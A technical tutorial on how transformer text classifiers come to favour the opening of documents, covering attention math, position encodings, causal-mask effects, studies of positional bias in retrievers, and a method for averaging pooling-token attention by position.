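# Using attention weights to find positional shortcuts in trained classifiers, and the limits of attention as an explanation

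## Classifiers, attention weights and positional shortcuts

A text classifier is a program that takes a document and returns a score for each label on a list, such as "spam" and "not spam" or "sport" and "business". Many classifiers run on a transformer, the neural network design also used in chatbots, though usually a much smaller one than chatbots use. According to Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, their uses include flagging spam, rating the urgency of support tickets and checking the safety of generated text. Roitman gives their response time as 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model that writes out its answer.

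During training, a classifier can learn to give the start of a document more weight than its content deserves. A transformer's attention weights seem well suited to exposing this shortcut. They measure how much the network draws on each position in the text when it updates another position, and averaging them over many documents takes little compute. But researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the average shows what the classifier's decisions depend on.

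### From document to label

Suppose a newspaper wants software to sort its archive by section. One 900-token article reports that a football club has gone bankrupt. It opens with Saturday's defeat and covers the court's ruling on the club's debts further down. The correct label is "business".

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a transformer that Google researchers released in 2018 and that many classifiers still build on, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. It puts a special token, [CLS], in front of every input (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, and the network updates these vectors layer by layer.

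Most of the traffic between positions runs through attention heads. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that nearly all later models use. In each head, three learned matrices turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value vector. For position $i$, the head then computes

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(e_{il})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

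The raw score $e_{ij}$, or attention logit, is the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$ so that high-dimensional vectors do not produce huge scores. The softmax converts the logits into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1 for each $i$. The head's output $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights. With three positions and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights always sum to 1, the weight on one position can rise when its own logit stays the same and the others fall.

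An attention heatmap normally shows the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, either as a full grid or as the row for a single position. It leaves out the value vectors, so a weight of 0.5 on a value vector close to zero appears as a bright cell even though it adds almost nothing to the output. Some charts plot a different quantity. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026), a study of a model that matches images with captions, plots the average logit by position. Unlike attention weights, logits have no fixed total, so the two kinds of curve are not directly comparable.

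A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one article yields 144 grids of weights. From the second layer on, the vector at position 400 no longer represents only the 400th token, because it may already contain information from elsewhere in the text. Bastings and Filippova (2020) make this point in *The elephant in the interpretability room* to argue against reading the weights as scores for words.

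To predict a label, the classifier has to reduce hundreds of vectors to one, usually by taking the final vector of a pooling token. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026), which covers models that turn text into vectors for search, describes the two common choices: a token in front of the text, such as [CLS], or the last token. Models that process text from left to right need the last token. For each token, they set the logits of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights zero, so only the last token can draw on the whole document.

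In BERT, the class probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top}),$$

where $C$ is the final [CLS] vector and $W$ has one row per label. For three newspaper desks, $W$ holds just 2,304 numbers. One consequence matters for anyone studying attention. In the last layer, only the pooling token's row of weights can affect the label, because nothing uses the other positions' outputs. In earlier layers every row can matter, since the pooling token draws on those other vectors later.

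### Where word order comes in

The attention formula does not depend on token position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs in the same way. A BERT-style classifier without position information would therefore give the bankruptcy article and a random scramble of its words the same class scores. If a BERT-style classifier favours the opening of a text, the preference must come from the position encoding or from a mask that limits which tokens can attend to which.

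BERT learns a table with one vector per position and adds the right entry to each token's vector. Write $x$ for the token part and $p$ for the position part, and the first-layer logit becomes

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(x_i + p_i)W_Q \cdot (x_j + p_j)W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Expanding this product gives four terms, one of which contains only $p_i$ and $p_j$. A head can therefore favour the tenth position regardless of which word is there. The position table also has a fixed length, which is 512 tokens in BERT. Devlin and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of the steps and 512 tokens for the rest, so the entries for later positions were trained for far fewer steps.

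Rotary encoding works differently. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For one pair of dimensions with rotation speed $\theta$, the dot product between positions $m$ and $n$ becomes

$$q_m^{\top} R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\, k_n ,$$

where $R$ is a rotation matrix, so position affects the score only through the distance $n-m$. With [CLS] at the front, though, distance from the pooling token is the same thing as position in the document.

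Su and colleagues list a decay with distance among the properties of rotary encoding, which would favour nearby tokens. Li objects that the individual terms rise and fall periodically, so the decay is not guaranteed for a particular head or pair of tokens. *LMK > CLS* (2026) nonetheless argues that rotary encoding biases [CLS] towards early text in search models, and more strongly in long documents. This argument is compatible with Li's objection if the decay is a tendency on average.

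Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, replace position vectors with a linear distance penalty. They subtract $m(i-j)$ from the logit, using a slope $m$ that they fix for each head before training. In their models with eight heads, the slopes range from 1/2 to 1/256. At the steepest slope, a token twenty places further back receives about 1/22,000 of the weight of an otherwise equal token, compared with 92% at the gentlest. The penalty favours recent text, so a classifier that pools the last token of such a model starts out biased towards the end of the article.

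Attention masks can also create a tilt. ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, accepts 8,192 tokens and uses rotary encoding. Only every third layer lets each token attend to the entire text, while the other layers limit it to a window of 128 tokens around it (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*). Because [CLS] is at the front, its window covers only the opening, so its attention averaged over all layers will peak near the start of the text even before the model is trained on any labels.

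### Three ways to favour the opening

If the classifier files the bankruptcy article under "sport", the obvious complaint is that it favours the start of the text, which could refer to any of three different faults.

The classifier may never have received the relevant text. If the input limit is 512 tokens, the software truncates the article, discarding everything after that point before the network runs. A court ruling that begins at token 600 would have no attention weight, and changing its text would not change the label. A longer input limit, or a second pass over the remainder, would let the classifier process the ruling.

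Or suppose the ruling begins at token 400, inside the limit. The network processes it and still outputs the label "sport", but moving the same paragraph to the top changes the label to "business". The classifier has a positional preference, meaning that the same content influences the label more in one place than in another.

Position itself can also serve as evidence. If the sports desk always names the club in the first five words, while the business desk opens with a sum of money and names the club a sentence later, the position of the name predicts the desk. A classifier that has learned this rule files an article under "sport" because the name comes early, and moving the name down a line could flip the label. The opening need not count for more than the rest, since a name in the second sentence is just as informative to this classifier as a name in the first.

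Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated a positional shortcut in an image classifier. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when they broke the link between location and shape.

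A classifier could have solved the original task using any of at least three features: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on ordinary images could not show which one it used. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it succeeds on test data resembling the training data but, unlike the intended solution, fails when conditions change.

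A positional shortcut is a shortcut that uses position as the cue. It works on the training data and fails when position no longer predicts the label or the location of the evidence. Many positional preferences reflect where evidence usually appears, so a preference for the opening is often reasonable. News writers, for example, put the main facts first, a structure called the inverted pyramid. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) cites earlier work by Coelho and colleagues, who found that web search models favour the beginnings of documents and attributed this partly to this style of writing and partly to the training method.

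A classifier that uses only the first paragraph can fail on documents that put the relevant information later. If 95 of every 100 articles reveal their desk in the first paragraph, such a classifier can score 95% on an ordinary test even if it gets all the others wrong. It may do badly on letters of complaint, which often begin with pleasantries, and people could evade a harmful-text filter with the same shortcut by writing a harmless first paragraph. Whether a positional preference is a fault therefore depends on the documents the classifier will be used on, so measuring the network alone can't settle the question.

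### What an explanation has to get right

Newspaper editors would find a heatmap that highlights the first paragraph convincing because they would look there too, but their agreement doesn't show that the model relied on that paragraph. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. People often confuse the two.

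Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of a bad prediction, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor better performance by users can establish that an explanation is faithful. They treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others. Such a claim needs a test, such as erasing the supposedly important words to see whether the prediction changes.

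They also oppose treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. For a developer looking for a positional shortcut, faithfulness matters more than plausibility, because a plausible but unfaithful heatmap could lead them to repair a classifier that works or trust one that doesn't.

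Suppose a developer averages the attention each position receives over all heads and ten thousand articles, and finds that the average is high for the first fifty tokens. The openings may be informative enough to justify this attention, or the classifier may rely on them too much. Some of the peak may also come from attention sinks, which are positions that receive high attention whatever they contain. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) found that, in one embedding model, the pooling token's attention only partly matched the model's actual bias towards early text. A high average at the start is therefore not enough to show that the classifier relies too much on openings.

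## How a classifier comes to rely on position

Before computing any attention weights, a developer can judge whether a classifier may rely on position by checking where the useful text lies in the training documents. If the evidence for a label nearly always comes early, a rule that favours the opening fits the training data almost as well as one that uses the whole text. The network's design can also bias the classifier towards certain positions, and researchers disagree about how much of the reliance on position comes from the data and how much from the design.

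### Skew in the training data

In news, the inverted pyramid puts most of the evidence near the top, and truncation can make the skew worse. If the newspaper's software cuts off the bankruptcy article before the court ruling, the network receives only the text about football, but the label is still "business". To fit that label, the network has to associate football words near the top with business. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* lists truncation and the make-up of the training data as hypothesized causes of bias toward early positions in text models.

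The labelling procedure can also introduce positional bias. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) compared two collections of questions and answers in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*. In MS MARCO, which comes from web search, answers cluster near the start of a passage, even though passages are only a few sentences long. In SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia paragraphs, answers are more evenly spread. Hofstätter and colleagues suspect that the annotators' task caused the difference. MS MARCO annotators judged ten passages for each question, which may have favoured passages with an early answer. When annotators in an earlier study saw one passage at a time, they picked answers from all parts of it.

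The same thing could happen in a newspaper archive. If the labellers skimmed only the first paragraph of each article, the labels would match the opening even when the main subject appears later.

### Training on a single answer position

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested an extreme case by training three question-answering models only on SQuAD questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage. These made up 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of randomly chosen questions. They scored the models by F1, which here measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

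BERT scored 85.06 overall after training on the random sample and 37.48 after training on the first-sentence questions. The model trained on first-sentence questions scored 85.81 on test questions with first-sentence answers but 12.12 on all the others. XLNet, a transformer that encodes relative positions, did only slightly better on the others, at 16.77.

BERT also learned to rely on position when the training answers all came from a later sentence. When Ko and colleagues trained it only on answers from the second sentence, it scored 43.14 on the full test set. The score rose to 52.89 for the third sentence, 58.01 for the fourth and 66.69 for later ones, although these training sets were smaller. Sentence lengths vary, so the fifth sentence starts at very different tokens in different passages, which makes position a less reliable cue. Shuffling the sentences in the first-sentence training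 set also made position less reliable, and BERT's score recovered to 81.90.

To study the positional bias inside BERT, Ko and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each word's input vector and the hidden vector at the same position in later layers. In the last layer of the skewed model, this similarity was high for the first few tokens and lower for later ones. It also correlated more strongly with the model's output scores than in normally trained BERT, especially in the last few layers. This correlation involves hidden vectors and isn't direct evidence about attention weights, but it suggests that the bias builds up with depth.

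These numbers may not transfer directly to a document classifier, for two reasons. First, an extractive question-answering model outputs the start and end positions of the answer, so it predicts position directly, which makes the shortcut unusually easy to learn. Second, the training data was completely skewed. BERT trained on all of SQuAD, where about a third of the answers lie in the first sentence, scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the rest, so this moderate skew did no visible harm.

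Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023), in *Technical Report*, looked for reliance on position in token classification, where a model labels each word, for example as part of a person's name. In CoNLL03, a standard set of news sentences, more than half of the person names fall within the first five words. Ben Amor and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 on the ordinary sentences, then repeated each test sentence up to ten times in one input and scored each copy separately. BERT's F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 90.66 on the single sentence to 88.35 on the tenth copy. GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, fell from 79.16 to 43.3, with large variation between runs.

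The skewed labels probably did not cause all of this. The repeated inputs are also much longer than the training sentences, 80% of which have 25 words or fewer. On a set of tweets whose labels are evenly spread over the first 25 words, BERT fell by more, from 78.63 to 74.4. Unfamiliar length explains that drop better than label skew does. The practical lesson for classifiers is similar either way, because only long documents have a four-hundredth token, so later positions get less training.

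Ben Amor and colleagues tried to reduce the reliance on position during training by either shifting the position numbers by a random amount or joining sentences in random order. Each method raised BERT's score on the tenth CoNLL03 copy to about 90, but neither helped on OntoNotes, a larger dataset.

### When the preference appears

Most classifiers start from a model someone else pretrained, so the preference for certain positions could exist before the developer trains on their own data. *Dwell in the Beginning* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2024) tracked a search model through three stages of training. The model was a version of T5, an encoder-decoder transformer, that could take up to 2,048 tokens.

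In the first stage, the model learned to fill in missing words, and did so equally well in all parts of a document. Its document vectors had no positional bias either. The second stage, contrastive pretraining, trained the model to give similar vectors to two excerpts from the same document and dissimilar vectors to excerpts from different documents. After this stage, a document's vector was closest to the vectors of its early parts. Fine-tuning on queries from MS MARCO, where half of the relevant passages start within the first 746 characters of the document, then strengthened the bias toward early parts.

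The second stage is surprising because Coelho and colleagues drew the excerpts at random from the whole document, so the labels did not favour the opening. They suggest that the inverted pyramid is the cause. If the first paragraph summarises the rest, it resembles a random excerpt more than a late paragraph does, and a vector that relies on it will do well. If they are right, a preference can arise without any skew in the labels. This is also a reason to check the starting model, since a classifier built on a search model may inherit a preference that one built on a plain language model would not.

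### Changing only the position of the evidence

These studies mostly used data that was already skewed or selected skewed subsets of existing data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) instead created the skew with newly written questions. A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks documents by similarity. Yu and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write questions answerable from only one part. They kept a question only if three separate ranking models all scored the intended part clearly above the other two.

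They drew four training sets from the surviving questions. The evidence was always at the beginning in one set, always in the middle in another, always at the end in a third, and balanced across the three positions in the fourth. Each set had about 40,900 examples and the same mix of document lengths. They trained eight base models on each set, 32 runs in all, keeping each model's other settings the same across its four runs. The eight included BERT, two sizes of ModernBERT, and four left-to-right models, one of which has no position encoding.

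In all eight models, the direction of the preference followed the training data. Qwen3-0.6B, a small left-to-right model, is typical. After beginning-only training, its ranking score (maximum 1) was 0.672 when the answer lay in the first 100 characters of a passage and 0.407 when it came after character 500. After end-only training, the score was 0.415 for early answers and 0.702 for late ones.

To compress such curves into one number, Yu and colleagues used the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI), which comes from *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025):

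$$\mathrm{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min(s)}{\max(s)},$$

where $s$ is the list of scores for the different evidence positions. If a model scores the same everywhere, its PSI is 0. If its worst score is half its best, its PSI is 0.5. For BERT-base the four training sets gave these results:

| Evidence in training | Mean score | PSI | Worst score as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.438 | 0.281 | 72% |
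| Middle | 0.432 | 0.371 | 63% |
| End | 0.408 | 0.533 | 47% |
| Balanced | 0.487 | 0.136 | 86% |

The PSI does not show which part of the text a model prefers, so a value of 0.3 could mean a preference for the opening or for the end. It also ignores the overall score level. A useless model that scores 0.02 at every position has a perfect PSI of 0, so the mean score should be reported alongside the PSI. Because the PSI uses only the highest and lowest scores, noise in a small group of test items tends to raise it.

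Yu and colleagues report that balanced training cut PSI by 56–87% compared with the worst of the three skewed training sets for each model. For BERT-base, the worst was end-only training, and balancing cut PSI from 0.533 to 0.136, or 74%. Beginning-only training is a more relevant comparison for a developer whose data favour openings, and there the cut was from 0.281 to 0.136, or 52%. Even 52% may be optimistic, because real collections are rarely completely skewed. Yu and colleagues tested no mixture between total skew and balance. Given Ko's result for BERT on the full SQuAD, the gain from balancing a mildly skewed collection could be small.

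Balancing can also lower scores on an ordinary test. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose evidence mostly lies near the start, the beginning-only models averaged 0.491 and the balanced ones 0.357, so choosing a model by its FEVER score would favor one with the shortcut. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the balanced models scored higher, 0.393 to 0.351.

Tests by Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned the position of the answers rather than the style of the generated questions. They tested the Qwen3 models, fine-tuned only on the English questions, on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. The beginning-only model's score still fell from 0.639 for the earliest answers to 0.300 for the latest, a PSI of 0.53. In tests that moved the same evidence within a document, physical position again explained most of the difference for the skewed models.

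### What a causal mask does over many layers

The rival explanation does not depend on skewed data. It applies to left-to-right models, in which a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this mask increasingly biases the model towards the start of the text as layers are added.

A text of three tokens is enough to show the mechanism. Let every token divide its attention equally among the positions open to it. After one layer, the third token's vector is one third each of tokens 1, 2 and 3. In the second layer it again draws a third from each position, but two of those positions now hold mixtures. Position 1 still holds pure token 1, because the mask left it nothing else to attend to. Position 2 is half token 1. Token 1's share of the third vector is therefore

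$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.61,$$

while token 3's share of its own vector has dropped to 0.11. One more layer takes token 1 to 0.79. The third token's attention was perfectly even throughout, so a heatmap of its row would look flat in every layer.

The effect is just as strong in a longer text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for this case of even attention. Integrating the formula shows that the first tenth of the text supplies 10% of the last token's vector after one layer, 33% after two and 60% after three.

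Wu and colleagues do not need the attention to be even. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s vector that traces back to input token $j$, with $t$ growing as layers are added. For every $j$ after the first they show that

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^{t},$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that no permitted attention weight falls below. The right-hand side shrinks to zero with depth, so in the limit everything traces back to token 1. The proof relies on the softmax, which never gives a permitted position a weight of exactly zero. Follow the information backwards from the last token, layer by layer, and each step stays put or moves to an earlier position. Every position except the first has a way out towards the start.

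A penalty on distance works against this. Take the linear penalty of Press and colleagues, with slope $m$. A route that leads back $x$ positions in total loses a factor of about $e^{-mx}$, however it splits the distance between layers. But the number of such routes is $\binom{t+x}{x}$, and it grows with both distance and depth. The influence of a token $x$ positions back is thus roughly proportional to

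$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx},$$

which peaks near $x^{*} = t/(e^{m}-1)$. In a 12-layer model, where $t$ is 11, the steepest of Press's slopes (1/2) puts the peak about 17 tokens back. The gentlest (1/256) puts it about 2,800 tokens back, so in any shorter document the first token has the most influence. A real model mixes heads with different slopes and will land somewhere in between. Rotary encoding can produce a similar decay, according to Wu and colleagues, but a much weaker one.

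The theorem describes a simplified network with one head per layer and no residual connections. In a real transformer, a residual connection adds each layer's output to its input, so a token keeps much of its own content. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point out that influence in deep pretrained models does not collapse onto the first token as the theorem predicts. When they included the residual path, with a strength estimated for each layer, the predicted influence was often U-shaped, high at both ends of the text. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the predicted and measured influence of input tokens was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residuals.

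*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that attention-based methods trace how information moves through a network but do not measure what a token contributes to the prediction. Herasimchyk and colleagues did check their results against measurements of that contribution, but in language models rather than classifiers.

### How far each explanation reaches

The mask can make a left-to-right model favour early text even when its training data do not. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by training small attention-only networks on sequences with the answer at random positions. The networks were biased towards earlier answers, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

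The causal mask cannot explain early bias in BERT-style encoders, because they don't have one. Their tokens can attend in both directions, so the first token is not limited to attending to itself. Yet search models built on encoders commonly favour openings, and Coelho's T5 did so even when its document vector was a plain average over the encoder's tokens. Training data can explain these cases, as well as the reversals that Yu and colleagues produced, which a fixed architecture could not produce by itself.

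A model's architecture limits which positional preferences it can learn from skewed data. When Yu and colleagues froze BERT's position vectors at zero, which removed its only source of word order, skewed training no longer created a preference for either end, and the model still ranked documents reasonably well. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, networks with a causal mask and no position encoding could learn to favour the first item but not the last, while networks with a position encoding learned both preferences.

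Some tendencies also survive retraining. Even after training only on examples with the evidence at the beginning, GPT-2's query and document vectors matched best when the evidence came at the very end, although its rankings followed the training data. Models differ in their initial preferences, too. *PosIR* (2026) found that NV-Embed-v2, a widely used embedding model, was relatively insensitive to the first 20% of a document. A developer should therefore check the training data first, but should not assume that the model favors the opening, or any position at all.

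### From search models to classifiers

The percentages above are poor forecasts for a classifier because nearly all of this evidence comes from retrievers. A retriever's document vector has to serve any query, so neglecting a paragraph makes retrieval worse for every query about that paragraph. A classifier has a short, fixed list of labels and can safely ignore most of the text. The training objectives also differ.

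The mechanism should carry over to classifiers, because both kinds of training reward any feature that separates right answers from wrong ones, and both often start from the same base models. Position is such a feature whenever it correlates with the evidence. The choice of pooling seems to matter little. Yu and colleagues trained ModernBERT with four kinds of pooling, including the [CLS] token that many classifiers use, and the model's positional preference matched the training data each time.

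Hofstätter and colleagues came closest to a direct test with one of the rankers they studied. It puts the query and the passage into BERT together and computes a score from the final [CLS] vector with a single linear layer, as a BERT classifier does. After training on MS MARCO, it did substantially worse when they rearranged the test passages so that answers could fall anywhere. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, however, found rankers of this type more robust than embedding models. Embedding models and a related design together lost 15.6% on average when the evidence came late. A ranker can match the query's words wherever they occur in the passage. A newspaper classifier has no query to help it find the relevant paragraph, so it may not be as robust.

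Balanced training is harder to arrange for a classifier, because an archive records each article's label but not the sentence that justifies it. Hofstätter and colleagues used a cruder method that does not need this information. They cut each training passage at a random word and swapped the two pieces, which spread the answers almost evenly through the passages but broke one sentence in each. Rankers trained this way did about equally well on original and rearranged passages. For the newspaper, the swap would have to come before truncation so that later paragraphs can reach the network. It would also remove a legitimate cue if the order in which a story is told does differ between two desks.

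## Computing an attention profile by position

Computing an attention profile takes one pass over a set of documents and no retraining. The calculation only involves averaging, but several choices in the process can make the curve slope even when every head attends evenly to the whole text.

### The formula

To check whether the newspaper's classifier favours openings, a developer can start from the attention weights that the pooling token $c$ gives to each token $j$ of an article $d$. Averaging them over a chosen set of layers $L$, with $H$ heads in each, gives one number per token:

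$$a_d(j) = \frac{1}{|L|\,H}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(\ell,h,d)}_{cj}.$$

The developer drops special tokens and padding, rescales the remaining numbers to sum to 1, cuts the article into blocks and adds up the weight in each. Let $a_d(b)$ be the total for block $b$, and $u_d(b)$ the total it would have if every head spread its attention evenly over the positions open to it. The profile is the average ratio of the two over $D_b$, the set of articles long enough to contain the block:

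$$R_b = \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{d \in D_b}\frac{a_d(b)}{u_d(b)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the block receives its uniform share, and a value of 2 means twice that. In pseudocode:

```
for article in articles:
    weights = run(classifier, article)      # layer, head, from, to
    rows = weights[chosen layers, all heads, pooling token, all tokens]
    store(rows)                             # for plotting each head
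    a = average of rows over layers and heads
    u = same average, with each row spread evenly over its open positions
    drop special tokens and padding from a and u; rescale each to sum to 1
    for block in blocks(article):
        ratios[block].append(sum(a[block]) / sum(u[block]))

profile[block] = average of ratios[block]
```

Storing only the pooling token's rows saves space. For the smaller BERT and a 512-token input, these rows contain about 74,000 numbers per article, while the full grids contain almost 38 million.

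### Which documents to run

The articles should resemble those the classifier will process in use, because whether a preference for openings is a fault depends on those documents. There should also be many articles, since the attention in any one depends heavily on its wording. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared the attention that tokens received in 67 language models. They subtracted the average effect of position and correlated each model's remaining attention with the consensus of the other models. The correlation was 0.87 when the model's attention and the consensus came from the same document and 0.02 when they came from different documents. A peak in a single article is therefore likely to come from its words, and the effect of position appears only after averaging over many articles.

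Some evidence suggests that a few hundred documents are enough for a stable profile. A post on *positional kernels of attention heads* estimated the positional part of attention in GPT-2 by averaging the key vectors at each position, and about 500 texts gave stable results. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* reports that profiles from eight natural texts and one scrambled text had correlations above 0.99 within each layer. However, those profiles measured each word's contribution to the output instead of attention, and they came from language models working on short passages. A developer can check whether a sample is large enough for their classifier by splitting the articles into two random halves and comparing the two profiles.

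Running the classifier on ordinary articles shows what it attends to in use, but these articles put the main facts first, so the profile mixes the effects of position and content. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* separates the two with test documents that each join several unrelated Wikipedia articles. The collection includes every possible order of each set, so every article appears equally often in each position. For example, a set of three articles yields six documents, and the collection has 1,002 of these three-article documents. Shuffling the paragraphs of a single news story would balance the content in the same way, but the result would read less naturally than a sequence of complete articles.

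### Whose attention to record

In a classifier with a pooling token, that token's attention is the obvious choice, because its row is the only one in the last layer that can affect the label. The alternative is to average the attention that position $j$ receives from all $n$ positions:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}.$$

Maiorca and colleagues use this average, usually after multiplying each weight by the size of the vector the head copies. It suits classifiers that average all the final vectors, since every row then affects the label directly. It is also useful in earlier layers, where any token can pass information to the pooling token. But a comma's attention to the next word counts as much as the pooling token's attention to the whole article.

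In left-to-right models, averaging over all positions also changes the baseline. Under uniform attention, position $i$ gives $1/i$ to itself and to each earlier position, so the average received by position $j$ is

$$u_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}.$$

Early positions receive more attention because more tokens can attend to them. In a network with no preference for any position, the five fifths of a long document get about 52%, 24%, 14%, 7% and 2% of the total. A developer who divided the first fifth's share by one fifth would find that the opening got 2.6 times its expected attention, even though the network doesn't favor it.

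*How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) derives harmonic weights of this kind for a causal layer that has no learned parameters and whose mask also stops each token from attending to itself. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* shows that a wide transformer produces close to the $1/i$ pattern at random initialisation, when the logits are near zero, so the baseline is roughly the profile of an untrained network. This does not affect a profile taken from the last token alone, because that token can attend to the whole document and has a uniform weight of $1/n$.

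### Which layers to include

The last layer has the most direct link to the label. *LMK > CLS* (Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) plots only that layer for its search models, and *CLIP Is Shortsighted* also plots only the last layer. But a profile of the last layer omits what the pooling token gathered in earlier layers. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* averages over the last six layers, which is a compromise between staying close to the label and including earlier layers.

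Layers can differ enough to make an average across them misleading. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, the share of importance on the most recent words grew with depth, while the share on the earliest words peaked in the early layers and then levelled off. Plotting a separate curve for each layer would show any such differences in a classifier.

Averaging over layers can also make a model like ModernBERT appear to favor the opening of an article, because in its windowed layers [CLS] can attend only to roughly the first 65 positions. If every head spread its attention evenly over the positions it can reach, those 65 positions of a 1,024-token article would receive 100% of the weight in the windowed layers and 6% in the others. Since two of every three layers are windowed, the average would be 69%. The developer can build the windows into $u_d$, as the pseudocode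 does, or use only the layers with full attention. The second option is easier to interpret, because a windowed layer cannot show whether [CLS] attends more to the opening than to the end.

### Token positions, blocks and unequal lengths

Position can be measured as the number of tokens from the start or as a fraction of the document's length. Token counts work better for finding a peak over the first few words, and for models with a learned position table, where a preference may be tied to particular entries. Fractions suit documents with a regular structure, such as reports that end with their findings. But a peak over the first ten tokens covers 10% of a 100-token letter and only about 1% of a 900-token article, so it looks narrower in the article when plotted by fraction. Grouping the articles by length and plotting attention both ways shows which measure fits. For a classifier that pools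 the last token, counting backwards from the end may fit better than either.

Computing the profile token by token gives the finest detail but also the noisiest curve. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* uses blocks of 128 tokens, which is reasonable for documents of several thousand tokens. But in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, the average logit of one model peaked within the first ten positions, and a block of 128 would have blurred that peak. A developer who suspects a shortcut tied to the first line can use single tokens there and larger blocks further down.

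Fixed-size blocks seldom divide an article exactly. A 900-token article split into blocks of 128 has seven full blocks and an eighth with only four tokens. The eighth block's total attention weight will be tiny, which can be mistaken for low attention to the ending unless the developer divides it by the block's share under uniform attention, 4/900. The ratio is still noisy with so few tokens, so it is sensible to leave out blocks that are less than half full.

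Differences in article length can make evenly spread attention appear to favor early positions. Suppose half the articles have 100 tokens, half have 400, and every head attends evenly. Each token receives a weight of 0.01 in the short articles and 0.0025 in the long ones. Averaging these weights by token position gives 0.00625 for the first 100 positions and 0.0025 for the rest, so the opening appears to get 2.5 times as much attention per token. The formula for $R_b$ avoids this problem because it divides by each article's uniform share before averaging.

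Software adds padding to shorter texts so that all texts in a batch are equally long. The mask gives padding a weight of zero, and including those zeros in the average would lower the curve at later positions. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* therefore divides the sum at each position by the number of captions that reach it. Fewer captions reach the later positions, so the curve is noisier there. The end of the curve also describes a different sample, since only the long captions reach it.

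### Special tokens

Special tokens such as [CLS] and the end marker can receive much of the attention without carrying any of the article's content. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, the start token alone received between 0.35 and 0.40 of the output token's weight, and the plot leaves it out. Including it in the first block would make almost any model appear to favour openings. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* shows the start and end tokens as separate bars, which is better than removing them silently because readers can see how much attention went to the article itself.

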